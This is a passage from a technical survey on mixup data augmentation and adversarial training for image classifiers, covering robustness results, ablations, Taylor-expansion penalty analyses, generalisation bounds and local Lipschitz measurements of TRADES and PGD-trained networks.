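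So mixup offered practically no protection against the ten-step attack. When an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the network's top five, the mixup network did worse than the ERM network under this attack, with an error of 95.8% against 93.4%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither network withstands the ten-step attack, but describe the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to FGSM, because its accuracy was 24.8% and that of the ERM network 9.3%. Such a ratio can be high even when both networks almost always fail. The same calculation would make the mixup network four times more robust to the ten-step attack, with 0.4% accuracy against 0.1%.

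A single-step test can be misleading because FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear within the radius. Suppose that, in one direction, moving the input by $\delta$ changes the loss by $\delta-\delta^2$, and the radius is 1. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM jumps to $\delta=1$, where the loss is back at its starting value and the attack appears to have failed. An attacker who takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the gradient after each one stops at the peak, $\delta=0.5$. A network can therefore score well against FGSM just because its loss curves more, which is close to the opposite of smoothness.

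Zhang and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot use the target's gradients. They computed the perturbations on one ERM network and applied them to a second ERM network and to the mixup network. With ten-step perturbations, the error rate was 57.3% for the second ERM network and 40.9% for the mixup network. The mixup network is less vulnerable to these transferred attacks, though part of the reason may be that two ERM networks share more weaknesses with each other than either does with a mixup network.

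### Mixed inputs or mixed labels

Mixup changes both the images and the labels, and either change might explain the lower test error. Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately in an ablation study, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time. One version mixed only the images and gave each blend the full label of whichever image made up the larger share. One control, label smoothing, left the images unchanged and moved a little of each label's weight from the correct class to the others. Another control added Gaussian noise to the images.

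Every version used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table shows test error in percent. Where several amounts of smoothing or noise were tested, it shows the lowest error.

| Training | Weak weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Mixup, inputs and labels | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Mixed inputs only | 5.17 | 5.72 |
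| Label smoothing only | 5.25 | 5.02 |
| Mixed inputs with label smoothing | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| Gaussian noise on inputs | 5.53 | 5.04 |

With each method at its better weight decay setting, mixing only the inputs gains nothing over ERM (5.17% error against 5.18%), and full mixup gains 0.94 points. With weak weight decay, which suits mixup but not ERM, full mixup gains 1.29 points, and mixing only the inputs appears to bring about a quarter of that. The main CIFAR comparisons also used the weak setting, so mixup's gains there are probably somewhat inflated. The controls are within 0.2 points of the best ERM figure, too close to rank them. In the three-run repetition by Shimada and colleagues, the mixup average on this network had a standard error of 0.08 points, so the 0.94-point gain is much larger than the noise.

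Soft labels are not the explanation either, because mixed inputs with smoothed labels still had an error of 4.98%. What full mixup adds is the link between label and mixing weight. A result that Shimada and colleagues restate makes this more precise. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is linear in the label, so the loss on a mixed label is

$$\lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde x),y_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(\tilde x),y_j)$$

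On average, mixup's loss equals that of a method that never mixes labels. This method labels a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog as "cat" seven times out of ten and "dog" the other three. Equivalently, it can always keep the first image's label and draw $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha+1,\alpha)$ distribution, which favours that image. The version that mixed only the inputs labelled this blend "cat" every time, so it taught the network a sudden switch at the halfway point, whereas mixup teaches a gradual change.

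Mixed and plain labels are equal on average, but mixed labels did better in practice when Shimada and colleagues trained networks with each. Each network averaged its predictions over 500 blends of every test image. Error on CIFAR-10 was 4.36% with mixed labels and 4.83% with plain ones. The difference may be because plain labels make each training step noisier.

It also mattered which images were mixed. When Zhang and colleagues mixed each image and its label only with those of one of its 200 nearest neighbours, the error was 4.98%, so most of the benefit came from mixing unrelated images. Mixing the network's internal representations instead of the images worked nearly as well after the first layers (4.44% error) but not after the later ones.

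### Mixup in current recipes

Mixup is now a standard setting in image training, usually together with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and splits the label between them by area. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, list eight training recipes from timm, a widely used library of image models. All eight include mixup and seven include CutMix. The pairing is especially common for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes a typical version, in which each batch gets either mixup with $\alpha=0.8$ or CutMix with $\alpha=1$, with equal probability, plus label smoothing. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) lists the same $\alpha$ values, and *Masked Swingers* (2026) uses them to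 fine-tune a network pretrained on unlabelled images. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), however, most of the convolutional networks are trained without either method.

These recipes reveal little about what mixup itself contributes. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026), for instance, switches mixup, CutMix and label smoothing on or off together. *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers and colleagues, 2026) isolated mixup on four vision transformers trained on ImageNet for 110 epochs, with three runs each. The networks without mixing were still trained with the usual changes to single images. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

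| Network, smallest first | Accuracy without mixing | Accuracy with mixup | Calibration error without mixing | Calibration error with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Wee | 77.94 | 76.22 | 6.29 | 8.69 |
| ViT-Little | 79.43 | 78.64 | 5.19 | 7.54 |
| ViT-Medium | 79.80 | 79.80 | 5.53 | 7.92 |
| ViT-Betwixt | 80.28 | 80.84 | 5.17 | 7.70 |

Mixup lowered accuracy in the two smaller networks, raised it only in the largest, and worsened calibration in all four. The effect on accuracy again depended on training length. After 110 epochs, ViT-Little was 0.6 points less accurate with mixup and CutMix together than without mixing, but after 320 epochs it was 0.6 points more accurate.

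Convolutional networks show a similar pattern in OpenMixup's *Mixup ImageNet Benchmarks*, a public set of comparisons. At 100 epochs, mixup changed the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 70.04% to 69.98% and that of ResNet-50 from 76.83% to 77.12%. At 300 epochs, ResNet-50 gained 1.1 points and ResNet-101 gained 1.7, while ResNet-18 still gained nothing. *InstructMixup* (2026) reports larger effects in both directions for two transformers. Mixup raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.70% to 80.80%, but lowered Swin-T's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.41% to 76.78%.

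A training recipe that already includes CutMix may not need mixup. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer in the OpenMixup benchmark, reached 75.66% accuracy without mixing, 77.72% with mixup, 80.13% with CutMix and 79.80% with both, although the strengths of mixing differed between these runs. Bassam and colleagues found that adding mixup to CutMix changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points on all four of their networks and lowered it on three.

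## Mixup rewritten as a penalty on slope and curvature

Mixup adds blended examples to the training data but no explicit penalty to the loss. Averaging a loss over altered inputs can still amount to a penalty on the function, as it does with Gaussian input noise. In 2020, Carratino and colleagues did this calculation for mixup, as did Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the inventors of mixup). Both groups start from the same loss, but they rearrange it differently and interpret mixup's effect on the slope differently.

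### Shrunken data with noise

A blend of 30% of image A and 70% of image B is also a blend of 70% of B and 30% of A. Carratino and colleagues use this symmetry to give the larger share, $\theta$, to a main example $x_i$ and the smaller share to a random partner $x_j$. At $\alpha=1$, $\theta$ is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, so its mean is 3/4. Averaged over all shares and partners, the blend and its label are

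$$\tilde x_i=\bar x+\tfrac34(x_i-\bar x),\qquad \tilde y_i=\bar y+\tfrac34(y_i-\bar y)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means of the training inputs and labels. Individual blends depart from this average, and the departures cancel out. Mixup is therefore exactly ERM on inputs and labels shrunk towards their means, with zero-mean noise added to both. The two kinds of noise are correlated, because the same partner and the same share produce both. If the partner is a dog, the image shifts towards that dog and the label shifts towards "dog".

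Shrinking the labels is a form of label smoothing. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha=1$, the entry for the correct class drops from 1 to 0.775 and each of the others rises from 0 to 0.025. Stronger mixing smooths the labels more, since the shrinkage factor falls from 1 at very small $\alpha$ to 1/2 at very large $\alpha$.

In the CIFAR-10 ablation described earlier, label smoothing alone did little for accuracy, but it has a clearer effect on confidence. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, Carratino and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average entropy of the predictions, which measures their uncertainty. With ten balanced classes and a factor of 3/4, the bound is at least a quarter of the entropy of a uniform guess, even if the same classifier would be completely certain without smoothing. When they tested LeNet on CIFAR-10, label smoothing made predictions less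 confident than ERM did, and mixup made them less confident still.

If the network learned from shrunken inputs to shrunken labels, it makes sense to use it that way on test data too. Carratino and colleagues propose shrinking the test input towards the training mean, running the network, and then undoing the shrinkage of the output:

$$\bar y\left(1-\tfrac1{\bar\theta}\right)+\tfrac1{\bar\theta}\,f\big(\bar\theta x+(1-\bar\theta)\bar x\big)$$

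Here $\bar\theta$ is the mean share, which is 3/4 when $\alpha=1$. When the classes are balanced, the output step amounts to dividing the logits by $\bar\theta$, which makes the predictions more confident. This rescaling is known as temperature scaling, a standard way to repair calibration. Practitioners normally tune the constant on held-out data, but here $\alpha$ determines it.

The rescaling improved accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with $\alpha=0.5$, it raised accuracy only from 77.66% to 77.80% but cut the calibration error from 7.1 to 2.8 percentage points. With milder mixing, $\alpha=0.25$, the calibration error rose from 2.4 to 2.9 points. Rescaling always made ERM networks worse, which is consistent with it correcting something specific to mixup. On artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, it raised the calibration error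 of the $\alpha=0.5$ network from 7.9 to 11.0 points.

### Three penalty terms

Zhang and colleagues start from the version of mixup that never mixes labels. Each training input $x_i$ keeps its label and moves part of the way towards another input $r$, chosen at random, to $x_i+(1-\lambda)(r-x_i)$. As the previous section explained, this version has the same average loss as standard mixup if $\lambda$ comes from a Beta$(\alpha+1,\alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha=1$, the weight $1-\lambda$ on $r$ has a mean of 1/3 and a mean square of 1/6.

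The next step is a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near $x_i$ by its value, slope and curvature there. It applies to losses of the form $h(f(x))-y f(x)$. Logistic loss has this form, and so does half the squared error, apart from a constant. The result is the ordinary loss plus three terms, which at $\alpha=1$ are the averages over the training set of

$$\begin{aligned}
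R_1&:\ \tfrac13\,(h'(f(x_i))-y_i)\;\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(\bar x-x_i)\\
R_2&:\ \tfrac1{12}\,h''(f(x_i))\;\nabla f(x_i)^\top C_i\,\nabla f(x_i)\\
R_3&:\ \tfrac1{12}\,(h'(f(x_i))-y_i)\;\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The factor $h'(f(x_i))-y_i$ is the prediction minus the label.

$R_1$ uses the first derivative to estimate how much the loss changes when an input moves a third of the way to the mean of the data. For a correctly classified point, the term is large when the score drops steeply along that path.

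$R_2$ penalises the squared slope, weighted by the matrix $C_i$. This matrix is the average of $(r-x_i)(r-x_i)^\top$, which equals the covariance of the data plus a term for how far $x_i$ lies from the mean. Slope is therefore penalised heavily in directions where the training data vary a lot. In a direction where they do not vary at all, slope adds nothing to the penalty, however steep the function is. An attacker can use such directions, which may be partly why mixup networks collapse under multi-step attacks.

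$R_3$ depends on the function's curvature and the sign of the error. Upward curvature reduces the loss when the prediction at $x_i$ is too low, because the function then rises as the input moves away from $x_i$, and downward curvature reduces it when the prediction is too high. The term is zero at points the network fits exactly.

### Shrinking the slope or matching a line

Zhang and colleagues read these terms as regularising the gradient, and $R_2$ on its own does push every slope towards zero. Carratino and colleagues arrive at a different target. They expand around the shrunken points, and because their noise moves inputs and labels together, the main penalty is a weighted squared distance

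$$\|\nabla f(\tilde x_i)-J_i\|^2$$

With squared error, $J_i$ is the slope of an ordinary linear regression fitted to the shrunken data, with some extra weight on example $i$. The penalty is zero when the network is as steep as a good linear fit and positive when the network is too flat.

The two points $x=-1$ and $x=1$ with $y=x$ show how the two expansions are related. For a line of slope $w$ and half the squared error, Carratino and colleagues' penalty is $\tfrac5{96}(w-1)^2$, which is smallest at the correct slope of 1. In Zhang and colleagues' version, $R_2$ is $w^2/6$, which is smallest at a slope of 0, but there is also a term $R_1$ equal to $w(1-w)/3$. As $w$ increases through 1, $R_1$ falls as fast as $R_2$ rises, so their effects on the slope cancel there. The two expansions give the same total loss here, so it is misleading to read $R_2$ by itself as the effect of mixup.

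This is the earlier result that mixup leaves linear least squares unchanged. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) derives it again and shows that mixup does affect the slope if Gaussian noise is added to the inputs afterwards. At $\alpha=1$, mixup scales the ordinary loss down to two thirds but leaves the noise penalty unchanged, so the noise acts as if its variance were 1.5 times as large.

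They also prove that the result fails for logistic loss, and for the model $b+wx^2$, which is linear in its weights but curved in its input. For example, suppose the points $-1$, $0$ and $1$ have labels $1$, $0$ and $1$. ERM fits them exactly with $x^2$. Mixup at $\alpha=1$ gives about $0.35+0.70x^2$, because it also trains on blends of the outer two points, all of which have the label 1. This moves the parabola part of the way towards the best straight line through the data, which is flat.

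For a two-class network with logistic loss, the penalty has a weight of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. The target $J_i$ also changes, so that the penalty compares the slope of the probability, not of the raw score, with the slope of the linear fit. The weight approaches zero as the network grows confident. At a probability of 0.999 it is 0.001, so the raw score could become very steep while adding little to the squared-slope term. The smoothed labels counter this by discouraging such extreme probabilities. With two balanced classes the shrunken label is 0.875, and a network that matches it has a weight of 0.109, about a hundred times as large. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this is why mixing inputs without mixing their labels does poorly.

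The two-point classifier from the section on linear models shows the effect of the smoothed labels. Exact mixup at $\alpha=1$ gives a slope of about 3.54. Carratino and colleagues' approximation, which includes the smoothed labels, is minimised at a slope of about 4.0. Zhang and colleagues' approximation uses the original points and labels. All its penalty terms shrink towards zero as confidence grows, so no finite slope minimises it. The same happens whenever a linear boundary separates the classes. This approximation is therefore a poor guide to how confident a classifier can become under mixup.

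### How good the approximations are

A Taylor expansion is reliable for small movements, but mixup moves an input on average a third of the way to another example. Both groups therefore checked their formulas numerically.

Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network on two moons, the toy problem with interlocking crescents from the first section. They trained each model once with mixup and once with the approximate loss, using the same random initialisation scheme. The loss curves stayed close throughout training.

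Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 with their approximate loss and got training and test curves similar to those of real mixup. They left out the curvature term because it made training unstable, so this test supports the smoothing and the slope penalty but provides no evidence about curvature. They also compared the size of the penalties across trained networks. The mixup network had the smallest penalties but not the smallest loss on the shrunken data, as expected if training compromises between the two. A test on two moons, with a fifth of the training labels flipped and a classifier built on 1,000 random cosine features, gave similar results.

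Even when the loss curves are close during ordinary training, the approximations may rank some functions incorrectly. The line and the wave from the first section are a hard case because both pass through the training points $-1$ and $1$ with $y=x$. The table gives half the squared error at $\alpha=1$.

| Loss | Line | Wave |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixup | 0 | 0.003 |
| Zhang and colleagues' expansion | 0 | −0.167 |
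| Carratino and colleagues' expansion | 0 | −0.039 |
| The same without the curvature term | 0 | 0.013 |

The exact mixup loss is lower for the line than for the wave, but both full expansions give the wave the lower loss, and even a negative one, which is impossible for an average of squares. Zhang and colleagues expand at the training points, where the wave is level and correct, so none of their terms measures its climb between those points. Carratino and colleagues expand at $\pm0.75$, where the wave is too far from zero and bends back towards the line. The curvature term lowers the loss for this bend by more than the error raises it. Without that term, the expansion correctly gives the line the lower loss, which suggests that dropping the term did more than stabilise the training.

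A related problem is that ReLU networks bend only at the borders between linear pieces, so the curvature term is zero at almost every training point. The formula therefore omits all the bending between two examples, even though that bending was the reason for using mixup.

### The link to adversarial loss

Zhang and colleagues use their expansion to connect mixup with adversarial training. For logistic regression with weights $w$ and predicted probability $p$, the second-order approximation of the loss under a Euclidean attack of radius $\eta$ is

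$$\ell+\eta\,|p-y|\,\|w\|+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|w\|^2$$

Suppose the inputs have mean zero and the model has no intercept. For a correctly classified example at $\alpha=1$, $R_1$ becomes

$$\tfrac13\,|p-y|\,|w\cdot x|=\tfrac13\,|p-y|\,\|w\|\,\|x\|\,|\cos(w,x)|$$

This matches the second term of the adversarial loss if $\eta$ is $\tfrac13\|x\||\cos(w,x)|$. With the same $\eta$, $R_2$ is at least as large as the third term. To get one radius for all examples, the theorem takes the smallest cosine and the smallest input length:

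$$\eta=\tfrac13\,\min_i|\cos(w,x_i)|\,\min_i\|x_i\|$$

The approximate mixup loss is then at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss at this radius. The result also holds for ReLU networks without bias terms, with the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ in place of $w$.

In the linear model, $\|x\||\cos(w,x)|$ is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. The radius is therefore at most a third of the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, so attacks of that size already cannot change the predicted class of any training point. The theorem limits the loss, and so how far an attack can reduce the model's confidence, but it gives no extra robust accuracy on the training set. For a ReLU network, the formula only extrapolates the distance from the slope at $x$, so an attack that crosses into another linear piece may still succeed.

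The cosine can also be tiny. Zhang and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on 100 random points in ten dimensions. The smallest cosine was 0.00002 before training and 0.06 afterwards, and the latter gives a guaranteed radius of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. Many points had much larger cosines, some above 0.8, so the guarantee is better for a typical point than for the worst one. They prove that, for logistic regression, the radius need not shrink to zero as the training set grows, provided the possible solutions do not point in all directions.

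The theorem also requires the model to classify every training point correctly, and it compares approximations of the two losses. In the two-point classifier, the approximate mixup loss and the adversarial loss both fall towards zero as the slope grows, but the exact mixup loss is lowest at a slope of 3.54. Zhang and colleagues claim robustness only against small single-step attacks. This fits the ImageNet results in the previous section, where mixup helped against FGSM but an attack of ten small steps removed nearly all the benefit.

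### From penalties to generalisation

A penalty can improve generalisation by ruling out functions that would fit noise. Statisticians measure the remaining freedom by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in a class can match random $\pm1$ labels. Zhang and colleagues consider linear predictors for which the average of $h''$ times the variance of the predictions is at most $\gamma$. With $n$ examples, they show that the complexity of this class is at most

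$$\max\left\{\left(\frac{\gamma}{\rho}\right)^{1/4},\left(\frac{\gamma}{\rho}\right)^{1/2}\right\}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma)}{n}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, and the constant $\rho$ prevents $h''$ from vanishing too easily. The gap between test loss and training loss then has a limit proportional to this quantity, plus a term for bad luck in the sample. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. A similar bound for ridge regression has the full number of input dimensions in its place. For images with 784 pixels that vary in only 100 directions, the mixup bound would be 2.8 times smaller. (With a little independent noise in every pixel, the rank is 784 again and the advantage is gone.)

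The bound holds for that class of functions, but the argument that mixup selects functions from that class is weaker. To derive the penalty, Zhang and colleagues divide each mixed input by its own $\lambda$, arguing that rescaling the data does not affect a linear model. That is true if every input is divided by the same factor, but $\lambda$ differs from blend to blend. The resulting penalty's coefficient is the average of $(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda^2$, which is infinite for every $\alpha$ up to 1. In least squares, this penalty would shrink the weights, whereas exact mixup does not change them.

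The extension to two-layer networks has the same problem. It mixes the hidden layer's outputs and uses squared error. Everything after that layer is linear, so the exact loss has the same minimisers as ERM.

In *Why Mixup Improves the Model Performance*, Kimura (2020) gives a simpler complexity argument. Kimura treats $\lambda$ as a constant and replaces each blend by its average over partners. The averaged inputs are closer together, which lowers an upper bound on the complexity. The argument is at best suggestive, because a lower upper bound does not prove that the complexity itself is lower.

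Kimura also measured the difference between training and test loss for a ResNet-18, averaged over ten runs. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 4, the difference grew from 0.006 to 0.130 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.049 to 0.182 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. This seems to contradict the original mixup results, in which a larger $\alpha$ shrank the generalisation gap. One possible explanation is that Kimura computed the training loss on blended examples, which are harder to fit the more strongly they are mixed.

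### Explanations without a slope penalty

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, later tested whether the straight-line relation between inputs and labels matters. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with different mixing weights for images and labels, chosen in three ways. The first drew the two weights independently between 1/2 and 1, the second gave more strongly mixed images less strongly mixed labels, and the third fixed the weights at 0.7 for images and 0.8 for labels. All three kept a substantial gain over ERM, comparable to that of standard mixup or better. They trained the networks without cropping, flipping or weight decay, so the gains may differ in a full training recipe.

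This is evidence against the idea that mixup works by teaching exact linear behaviour. It is weaker evidence against Carratino and colleagues' account, because the partner image still supplies part of both the input and the label. By their covariance formula, independent weights preserve 60% of the average correlation between the two kinds of noise. But the reversed weights preserve only 20%, and the gain persisted with those weights too.

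Zou and colleagues propose that mixup helps networks learn rare features, such as a black coat when most cows in the training pictures are brown. They model each input as a set of patches. One patch contains a feature of the input's class, which is rare with small probability $\rho$ and common otherwise. Other patches contain random noise, or faint traces of the common features of either class, which can mislead the network.

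An ERM network in this model first learns the common features. It then fits the few examples with rare features by memorising their random noise, which is faster than learning the features. Training error reaches zero, but on new examples with a rare feature, the faint misleading traces determine the prediction, and about half of these predictions are wrong. Zou and colleagues prove that the test error stays above $\rho/2.01$.

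Mixup puts common and rare features into the same patch, so an update that strengthens the network's response to the common feature also strengthens its response to the rare one. At some point in training, the test error falls almost to zero. The proof covers a two-layer network with squared activations and a fixed mixing weight. It also assumes that the frequency of rare features, $\rho$, falls in proportion to $n^{-3/4}$ as the data set grows. For 10,000 examples that is roughly one in a thousand, so the gain in overall accuracy would be small unless the data contain many kinds of rare features.

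*Mixup Regularization* (El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProbMix, which runs the network separately on two unmixed inputs and combines the two predicted distributions. This amounts to mixing the logits for classification, and the predicted means for regression with a fixed noise level. ProbMix is identical to ordinary mixup for a linear or logistic regression model, but the two differ for a deep network because ProbMix never evaluates the network at points between the training inputs.

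That difference isolates the part of mixup that depends on the space between examples. In regression with a fixed noise level, every ProbMix error is a mixture of two ordinary errors, even for a deep network. By the least-squares calculation, ProbMix then has the same solutions as ERM, so any change that ordinary mixup makes to the solution in this setting must come from the blended inputs. El-Laham and colleagues use networks that also predict the noise level, so ProbMix can still help. Some version of it gave the best-fitting predictive distributions on seven of eight regression data sets, though sometimes by a small margin. They leave a theory of its generalisation to future work.

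Under the rare-feature account, mixup helps through the features that a network learns early in training, so the benefit should survive when mixup stops partway through. The penalty accounts do not predict this, because a penalty acts only while it is part of the loss. Zou and colleagues tested the prediction by switching to unmixed examples after a certain number of steps, and the test error was comparable to that of mixup throughout, or lower.

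## Measured smoothness of adversarially trained image classifiers

Adversarial training with a single attack step and a small radius acts roughly like a penalty on slope at the training inputs. This approximation does not show how smooth a network becomes after many steps of PGD training, or whether it is also smooth at images outside the training set. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured both on networks trained with six methods.

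### Estimating the local constant

Around each test image $x$, they searched the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ for the point $x'$ that maximises

$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x-x'\|_\infty}$$

The ratio's numerator is the sum of the changes in all the network's outputs, and its denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. The search works like PGD but increases this ratio instead of the loss, taking ten steps that are each a fifth of the radius. The published figure is the average of these maxima over the test images.

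The search can miss the steepest point, so the figure is an underestimate. The figure also depends on the scale of the outputs. If $f$ stands for the logits, as the size of the figures suggests, then halving every logit halves the constant without changing any predicted class. A low constant can therefore partly reflect low confidence.

### TRADES

One of the six methods, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error rate into two parts. The first is the ordinary error rate. The second, the boundary error, is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within the attack radius of its decision boundary. The training loss has a term for each part:

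$$\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x),f(x'))$$

The second term compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the prediction at the clean input. It does not use the label, so it penalises any change of output within the ball, even where the prediction is wrong. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty relative to fitting the labels. With $\beta=0$ the method is ERM, and a very large $\beta$ favours a constant function.

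For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%, but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and then 81.7%. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### What the measurements showed

The table gives Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for a wide ResNet, with a perturbation radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage points. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Two of the methods penalise slope or non-linearity directly instead of training on attacked images.

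| Training | Local Lipschitz estimate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 425.71 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 80.74 | 21.32 | 14.16 | 3.94 |
| Local-linearity penalty | 94.68 | 91.44 | 22.05 | 8.56 | 4.50 |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51 | 43.51 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 28.01 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 14.80 | 44.60 |
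| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 22.42 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 14.23 | 47.67 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 13.05 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 14.47 | 42.65 |

Adversarial training reduced the constant 16-fold, and TRADES with $\beta=6$ reduced it 33-fold. The constant also fell on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, from 32,229 under ERM to 288 under adversarial training and 201 under TRADES. For the larger of two networks on MNIST, it fell from 23.1 to 6.1 and 1.4 respectively. All these figures come from test images, so the smoothness extends beyond the training set.

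Smoother networks were mostly more robust, but a large difference in smoothness can accompany a small difference in robustness. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with $\beta=1$ had a constant of 2,145, seven times that of adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was only 2.4 points lower. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are unreliable.

### Smoother networks with wider gaps

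The clean generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 was 6.19 points for ERM and 16.33 for adversarial training. The adversarially trained network got 99.84% of the clean training images right, so it did not lose test accuracy by failing to fit the data. (The robust gap of 50 points is the subject of the next section.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that imposing local smoothness on neural networks, at least by these methods, appears to hurt generalisation. This is the opposite of what one would expect from linear classifiers. If every training point has a score of at least 1 on the correct side, every point lies at least $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary. A gentler slope (smaller $\|w\|$) then means a wider margin, and wide margins come with better guarantees on test error.

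Their own results are less uniform than that. Adversarial training had the widest gap. The smoothest network, TRADES with $\beta=6$, had half the constant of the adversarially trained network and a gap of 14.47 points. On the larger MNIST network, the smoothest model had the smallest gap, 0.02 points compared with 0.49 for ERM. The gradient penalty narrowed the gap on Restricted ImageNet from 4.25 to 2.61 points but more than doubled it on CIFAR-10.

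Part of the explanation may be that adversarial training restrains the function only in small balls around the training images, so it can still climb steeply between them, like the wave in the first section. A penalty on the global Lipschitz constant restrains the function everywhere. Finlay and colleagues proved that such a penalty supports generalisation, because the fitted functions converge to the solution for the full data distribution as the training set grows, though slowly in high dimensions.

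Yang and colleagues then added dropout. The arrows in the table run from the result without dropout to the result with it.

| Data and training | Local Lipschitz estimate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 16.5 → 11.7 | 91.7 → 93.1 | 54.2 → 57.9 | 5.1 → −0.1 |
| SVHN, TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 5.2 → 3.3 | 91.8 → 93.5 | 58.1 → 63.2 | 5.4 → 0.5 |
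| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 26.2 → 31.6 | 83.5 → 85.2 | 43.5 → 43.1 | 16.3 → 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 13.1 → 8.1 | 84.5 → 84.7 | 48.6 → 52.3 | 14.5 → 11.9 |

Dropout narrowed the clean gap in all four cases and almost closed it on SVHN. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, the gap narrowed while the network became less smooth, which is further evidence that the local constant does not determine the gap. Dropout did not make robust networks as accurate as ERM on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network reached 86.4% on clean images and ERM with dropout reached 93.9%.

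### The separation theorem

Yang and colleagues argue that this cost is avoidable in principle. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, define

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}_i)$$

where $\mathcal{X}_i$ is the set of all inputs of that class, and predict the class with the smallest value. By the triangle inequality, moving $x$ changes its distance to a class by no more than the length of the move, so each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. At an input of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_i$ is at least 2. After a perturbation shorter than $r$, $f_y$ is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the prediction remains $y$. This classifier makes no errors, with or without an attack of that size.

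To check whether real images meet the condition, they computed the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest distances in the maximum norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data | Between training images | From test to training images | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
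| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

These distances correspond to $2r$, so $r$ is 0.106 for CIFAR-10, more than three times the attack radius. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Ordinary network architectures can represent such a classifier. When Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images, it classified all of them correctly, and 99.99% of them correctly under attack.

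But the theorem only proves that such a function exists, and the function it constructs uses the distance to every possible image of a class. If distances are measured only to the training images, the same formula gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image and has no guarantee on new images. The separation condition is also very easy to meet. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the closest training images with different labels were still 0.125 apart, about twice the 0.062 required for an attack radius of 0.031. A smooth, robust and perfectly accurate function therefore exists even for random labels, although no method could learn it from the training set.

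### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) take the opposing view in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a classification problem in which no amount of data removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but with $\eta=3/\sqrt d$ the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

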